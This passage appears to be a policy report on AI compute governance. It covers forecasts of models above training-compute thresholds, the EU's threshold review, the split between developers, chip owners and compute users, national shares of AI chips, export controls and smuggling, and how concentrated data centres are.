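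They then divide the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the total, and those between ten and a hundred times smaller used 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assume this pattern continues. They fill each size band with random models until the band's compute runs out, count the models above each threshold, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets.

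| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on past years. Every observed count for 2020 to 2023 fell within their 90% range, which they call considerable evidence that the ranges for later years will hold. This overstates the result, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested. The ranges were also wide. For 2023, the range was 36 to 128 models above 10^23, and the observed count was 54. Their forecast of 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 was close to Epoch's count of 24, but they had set that year's largest run to its known size. Epoch's test is more convincing because Epoch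 held back the later data.

### The forecasts against the record

Epoch's median forecast for the end of 2026 is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's is 24. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models and share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

The public record for the same date lists at most three models. That is below even Epoch's conservative figure of 10, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because the record contains almost nothing after July 2025. Two or three models had passed 10^26 by then, in the first six months after Grok-3. To reach 10 by the end of 2026, developers needed to train only seven or eight more in almost a year and a half. If the leading models are at 10^27 or above, every new base model from a leading developer or a rival within a factor of ten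 passes 10^26. So 10 looks like a safe minimum. Reaching 30 would take either many rivals that close behind or several new base models from each leader, and no public data shows whether either has happened.

There is some reason to expect a number below the median forecast. Even in its conservative scenario, Epoch assumed that developers would release more notable models each year, but Stanford HAI counted fewer in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch had already noticed a slight fall since 2021 in the number of notable models with known compute, which it attributed mostly to delays in reporting. If the fall is real, it would affect Epoch's 2030 forecast most, because by then the total number of models matters more than the number near the frontier.

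The forecast for 10^25 looks more accurate. Kumar and Manning expected 45 models by the end of 2025, and Epoch had counted 33 by the middle of that year. Kumar and Manning expected another 32 during 2026, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

### Why a fixed threshold captures more models every year

Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. In the same simulation, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run barely changes, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The steep rise comes from growth in the size of the largest runs rather than from more models being trained near that size each year.

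Kumar and Manning assume that models ten times smaller get about a tenth as much compute in total. Each also needs only a tenth as much, so every factor-of-ten band below the largest run holds about the same number of new models, roughly 15 a year. The largest run grows about fourfold a year, which is 0.6 of a band. Another 0.6 of a band therefore rises above any fixed threshold each year, and the annual number of new models above it increases by about nine. The forecast for 10^25 operations follows this pattern closely, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total grows by more each year, but more slowly than an exponential would.

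The steady figure of 15 models a year rests mostly on an assumption about the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If models are spread evenly across the top band on a logarithmic scale, their number is about 2.3 divided by that share. The middle of the range Kumar and Manning chose for the share is about 16%, which gives 15 models. A share of 50% would give 5 models, and a share of 5% would give 46. They favoured smaller shares for 2025 onwards because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. Their uncertainty about the share would be enough to produce the 90% range of their result, 6 to 35 models a year. The observed number was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years 2020 to 2023, with no steady rise. In Epoch's median scenario, it grows slowly to 11 a year in 2030.

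Whether a rising count makes a treaty harder depends on what the treaty is meant to control. The rise is no obstacle if the treaty targets only the most advanced models at any given time. But if the danger begins at some absolute level of ability, every model past that level matters, however far ahead the leaders have moved. Kumar and Manning similarly argue that the better kind of regulatory threshold depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

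Relative thresholds also have practical problems. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set the threshold every three months at a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. The regulator would need to know how much compute that model used. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while Sacks' figure for the leading models would put it at 10^26. Epoch avoids some of this difficulty by defining frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, but it still needs estimates to rank them. A developer planning a long run also can't be sure where the threshold will be when the run finishes.

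A relative threshold also can't cap the largest run, because a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run rises whenever someone trains a larger one. A treaty that capped training would therefore need a fixed limit. If the cap held, the largest run would stop growing, and the number of models just below the cap would keep rising as other developers caught up. Neither forecast covers this case, and Epoch says its forecast doesn't account for the effect of regulation on the number of models.

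### The EU's review of its threshold

The EU has been discussing a higher threshold since at least July 2025, when the Commission planned to brief member states in September on how it might update the figure (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The French company Mistral had two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded both. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported a revision.

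The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it drafts itself. The Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. If the aim is instead to cover every model above a certain level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach that level with less compute.

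In February 2026, the European Commission's priorities for the year included the review of the threshold but not work on the broader criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. The Commission's page on the obligations still lists the threshold as under review and gives no date for a decision.

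Sacks made the same argument on 30 November 2026, when he objected to a proposed US federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he put at about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. He warned that it would burden smaller developers and so help the best-funded ones, according to EconoTimes.

If a regulator raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations now, in about two years it would have roughly as many models to supervise as it would have today at the lower threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028.

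## Who counts as an actor: developers, chip owners and compute users

The same company often trains several models, so the number of models overstates the number of parties a treaty would have to bind. The number of actors depends on whether analysts count developers, which train the models, chip owners, or compute users, which run work on chips they own or rent. Google is all three. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models and use a lot of compute but own almost no chips. Oracle owns a large number of chips but has no model on Epoch AI's list.

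### Developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
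| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have no model estimated above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so ordinary estimation error could take all four off the list and leave eight of the twelve developers. Error could also add developers, such as the Chinese company Kuaishou, whose video generator Kling is one of the 22 models that Epoch could not rule out. OpenAI and Google trained all eight models without a compute estimate, so they may also have trained models above 10^26 FLOP, as xAI and Anthropic have.

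The list covers everyone who has ever trained such a model, including companies that have since stopped doing so or been bought. For example, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and SpaceX has bought xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI.

The list ends in mid-2025. By late 2026 the number of developers was probably above twelve, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer large. About 2,900 H100s could complete one in 100 days.

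Counting developers by ability gives a different list. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. DeepSeek isn't on Epoch's list because its V3 model took about a third of 10^25 FLOP. Aramco and Inflection are on the list, but Amodei mentioned neither. A treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have covered Aramco's model but not DeepSeek's.

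### Chip owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from Google's own chips, called TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

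Chipmakers don't publish lists of who bought what, so Epoch estimates each company's purchases. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what the companies say they spent on equipment and buildings. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

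Epoch also counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. This helps explain how the hyperscalers hold 71% of all AI compute while buying only a little over half of the compute Nvidia sells.

These figures give the largest owners' share, but not how many owners there are. Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest, which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch also says that outside investors or data-centre builders may own part of the compute it credits to a technology company, as they do at some of xAI's sites. The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales to its top five customers grew more slowly than its sales to other customers.

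### Compute users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five large American developers at the end of 2025, to show who actually uses the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
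| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

For each developer, Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges at random many times, and calculates the total each time. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the inputs.

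The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips matched what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, and divided the capacity by the power each type of chip draws in a server. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that was enough for 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

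Anthropic published no such figure, so Epoch relied on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so not a neutral source, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The memo's figure would mean that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute that year. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper, which could explain this difference. Epoch also estimated that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

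The computing power available to Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is hard to estimate because each lab shares chips with the rest of its parent company. Epoch estimated that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate for Meta assumes that its lab gets about half of the company's chips, while the systems that choose posts and advertisements use most of the rest.

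What counts as "use" is also unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, although they could raise it by up to 25%. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them.

The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but Epoch assumes that a chip takes three months to install. On that basis, the five developers used 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were operating, and the share rises to about half.

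Epoch AI (2026) chose these five compute users because it believes they have the most compute and because it knows the American industry best. It has not yet covered the leading Chinese developers, so its list does not show how many important compute users there are in the world. Its estimates also include the compute these companies use for all their work, not just training. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users.

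Of the five hyperscalers, only Google and Meta also have labs among these five users, so the two groups together contain eight companies.

### One data centre, several responsible parties

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built. It contains more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic planned to use it to serve subscribers to its chatbot, Claude, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and neither company announced a training run there. But the site would be large enough for one. Epoch estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40% of peak speed.

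If Anthropic did train a model there, Anthropic would be the developer and the compute user, and SpaceX would be the chip owner. The United States would be the host state, meaning the state where the chips are located. A treaty that regulated developers would make Anthropic responsible for the run, while one that licensed data centres would make SpaceX responsible, even though SpaceX might not know what Anthropic was running.

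A second site, Colossus 2, is harder to classify. On 7 May, Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would continue to run its own work there. By 20 May, SpaceX had disclosed in its stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic was renting capacity across both sites and that SpaceXAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Two rival developers were therefore using the same data centre, and one of them belonged to the site's owner. An inspector could not tell from the site's total power use how much of it went into Grok 5.

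The arrangement can also change quickly. By October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). After an initial fixed period, either company can end them with 90 days' notice (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, puts the earliest dates for notice at January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If an agreement ended, SpaceX could use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. A treaty register of who used which chips would need updating at least every few months.

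Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini reports that all three compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic is also developing another source of compute, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the chips. Google rents some compute from SpaceX. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. A limit on Anthropic's training could therefore cost SpaceX money even if SpaceX stopped training its own models.

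### Who could train a model above 10^26 FLOP

At most a handful of developers had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, but many more organisations could get enough chips to do it. For a run of 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the number of H100s needed is:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

That is less than 0.2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. In principle, those chips could have carried out about 550 such runs at once. The number of potential developers is much lower, because most of the chips were busy with other work and many were in clusters too small for such a run.

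Renting the chips for the run would cost far less than buying them. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle of the range Epoch used for Anthropic's costs in 2024, renting would cost $140 million. Epoch reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, which would raise the rental cost to about $180 million. Buying the chips with their servers and networking would cost about $1 billion.

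Smaller developers already rent on this scale. Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Even at $5 an hour per chip, more than twice the price above, that would rent about 41,000 H100-equivalents. Reflection AI isn't on Epoch's list, but it appears to have access to enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

A developer also needs skilled staff, and Meta's experience suggests that they are harder to get than chips. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, more than three times the number needed. In 2025 it still spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a data company, and offered researchers very large pay packages.

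The data requirement is large too. If Meta had scaled up Llama 3.1 405B to 10^26 FLOP with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the model would have had about 660 billion parameters and needed about 25 trillion tokens. The developer would have to collect and clean that much text, or use more compute to generate some of it.

The final run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI devoted around 900,000 H100-equivalents to this work, about thirty times the number needed for the run above. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer could avoid some of that expense by copying published methods, but would still need to run many tests before risking $180 million on a single run.

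Finally, the chips have to work as one cluster. They constantly exchange results during training, so they need very fast connections. 29,000 chips scattered across small data centres would spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s and announced two clusters of 24,000, either of which would have needed about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

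Nobody has published a count of the organisations that have all of this. The five developers in Epoch's estimates have enough compute, since even SpaceXAI had about 21 times the number of chips required. Microsoft and Amazon also have plenty of chips and their own AI divisions, though neither has a model on Epoch's list. If a treaty limited only developers that had already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, either company could become a new developer without buying more chips.

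### Two companies' growing share of compute

While more organisations can afford a run of a given size, the largest developers are taking a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. In what it called a naive illustration, it started from 20% and assumed that the two companies would quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI had recently done, while the world total tripled. Their share would then grow by a third each year, and after five years it would be:

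20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

Epoch rounds this to about 80%. The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two companies' share would reach only 52%. More recent figures imply a higher share. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grew that slowly and the two companies kept quadrupling theirs, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years, so they would have to slow down before then.

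So far, their spending roughly fits Epoch's assumption. Josh You found that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch expects a dollar to buy about 30% more computing power each year, so compute should grow somewhat faster than spending unless rental prices keep rising.

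Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. In Epoch's illustration, their share does not pass 50% until early 2029. Patel expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. In either case, the two companies could control this compute while other companies owned most of the chips.

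The trend may become too expensive to continue that far. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Once the two companies had taken most of the existing supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling annually. Some of the capacity they have ordered may also never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors note that about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as suppliers raising the money, or can be cancelled.

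Even if the two companies reached 84%, the number of developers able to train a model above 10^26 FLOP would probably still rise. In Epoch's illustration, the world's compute grows 243-fold in five years, so the 16% left for everyone else would be nearly fifty times what they have now. But the largest runs would probably grow much more than that, leaving most of those developers far from the frontier. The number of developers within a factor of ten of the largest run could fall to two even as the number above a fixed threshold kept rising.

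## Which states and data centres hold the chips

Companies own and use most of the world's AI chips, but only states can sign a treaty. The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China about a tenth. Nearly half of the world's AI chips are in about a hundred known data centres.

### National shares

The most quoted shares are 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses these figures and cites Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of connected AI chips. Epoch dates the American and Chinese shares to May 2025, although the memo labels its chart October 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares because it analyses the same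 dataset, so it is not independent evidence.

That dataset covers only a small part of the world's chips. The memo's chart shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined, a total of about 1.4 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total was growing 3.3-fold a year, it was about 10 million in May 2025, and the dataset covered about 14% of it. The website *US vs China* likewise puts the dataset's coverage at 10% to 20%.

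Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound, because the dataset includes only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. But the dataset also misses most American chips, so China's true share could still be lower than the data suggest. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI compute in June 2025 at 788 × 10^18 operations a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the number in the memo.

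Customs records give a newer and broader estimate. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade data show where they go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). From these data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

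| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips, by owner's home country | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Chips, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |

The American figure in the second row is a minimum because it includes only the five hyperscalers. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Adding these to the about one million that Chinese companies had bought openly would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. The customs figure of 10% falls within that range and is a better guide for late 2026 than the older 15%.

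Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, using Epoch's data on chip owners. This is about twice the share in the table because the forecast measures chips by the electricity they draw, which raises the shares of countries with less efficient hardware. The forecast assumes China will have about 15% in 2031 and projects about 5% for Europe.

### Hosting, ownership and control

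*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those on its territory. Of the AI supply chain positions that Liu and Turobov track, Swiss companies hold nine, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its activities is enough on its own to give a government control.

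The state that hosts a data centre can inspect it or cut off its power. The state where the chips' owner has its headquarters can order the company to stop using the chips or renting them out, even if the chips are abroad. To order a training run, a government needs authority over a developer and access to enough chips.

If an American cloud company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, either country could stop a training run there, but neither could easily start one against the other's wishes. The Emirates could shut down or seize the data centre, and the United States could order the company to switch it off. American inspectors would need the Emirates' consent to enter. If the Emirates seized the chips, it would still need a developer able to use them, and it could not expect repairs or replacements from the American suppliers.

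A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia is harder to assign to one country. National shares based on chip location would credit the compute to Malaysia, but China can direct the developer, which can send the finished weights home over the internet. China could therefore gain a new model without hosting any of the chips used to train it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about as many as Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

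Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has legal power over the lab and its British staff. According to Epoch AI, the lab presumably uses mostly chips owned by its American parent, Google. Its next big site may also be American, since Epoch AI links the lab to Goodnight, a data centre in Texas that should reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. Britain could forbid the lab's British staff to work on a training run, but it could not make Google supply the chips.

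The number of states that matter to a treaty depends on whether it needs states that can start a large training run or states that can stop one. The twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's list have their headquarters in four states: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Only the United States and China have well-resourced developers trying to build frontier models, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Many more states host chips. A treaty that limits training mainly needs the states that can stop a run, which outnumber those that can start one.

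### Export controls and the remote-access rule

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries since 2022, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). It can do this largely because American companies design most of these chips. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The United States also restricts the sale of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for China to produce its own chips.

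Anthropic calls the export controls extremely successful and wants them tightened. It competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it points out that leading Chinese labs name a shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it.

Smugglers have weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with alleged diversions from legitimate suppliers and adjusts for false reports and missed cases, and the other starts with the sellers of smuggled chips in China and the volumes they trade. The two estimates overlap substantially, and their combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server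 exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Washington has also loosened the controls at times, and now allows some sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in a year, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

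Until recently the controls also left a large gap. They governed where chips went, so Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips abroad. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

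The rule is harder to enforce than a ban on shipments. US officials are considering ways to check where a chip is, but a chip in an approved building in Malaysia can still run a Chinese developer's work. Regulators would need to know who the customer is, but the terms on which AI companies rent data centres are often secret.

### What China can make itself

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei makes fewer chips, and each is slower. Its 910C performs about 0.76 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 perform about 2.5 times as many as the H100.

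Epoch AI expects the gap to widen. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only 11%.

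Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports paused.

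Huawei's chip output matters much more for whether China can reach a fixed compute threshold than for whether it can match the largest training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 38,000 of Huawei's 910Cs on the optimistic assumption that they work as efficiently. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, enough for more than 20 such runs at once. Export controls can no longer keep China below 10^26 FLOP, though they can keep it well behind the leaders.

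### National compute programmes

In late 2025 the EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Even if those chips were as slow as an H100, each site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If they were as fast as a B200, the five together would hold 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than the largest American data centre holds now. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 chips, is already running.

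Countries outside Europe have comparable plans:

- **The Gulf.** In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. At 2.5 H100-equivalents a chip, either company could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.
- **South Korea.** Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four large companies. No single buyer would get most of them.
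- **India.** The government's subsidised pool had passed 38,000 chips by late 2025, but several cloud companies supply them and many users share them.
- **Japan.** ABCI 3.0, a public cluster that opened in January 2025, has 6,128 H200s. It would need more than 15 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

These programmes increase the number of states that could cross a fixed threshold, but they don't bring those states close to the frontier, and most depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, roughly the EU's whole commitment, and they think no mid-sized economy can keep up alone. They propose that such countries pool their chips, researchers and data. If the partnership worked, it would add one frontier developer but give several governments a stake in it, so the count of states would rise by more than the count of developers.

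### How concentrated the sites are

Epoch maintains two lists of sites. The 75% and 15% shares come from the older one, GPU Clusters, which has over 500 entries and relies mainly on company disclosures and news reports. The newer one began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 American sites. It also uses satellite images and permits, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

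Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the newer list covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute by early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September the list had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It had 99 sites by late November, so adding 13 sites raised coverage by only about two percentage points. The world total was also growing, and many of the remaining sites are small.

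The five largest data centres are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding the power used for cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
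| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five have 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts on the list, or 28%. None of the next five can be larger than Fairwater Atlanta, and they must average at least 120 megawatts, which is the average for all 94 sites outside the top five. The top ten therefore have between 32% and 48% of the listed power. If compute is proportional to power and the list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, the top ten hold roughly 15% to 22% of the world total. The top hundred hold about half, or somewhat more if Epoch has missed any large sites.

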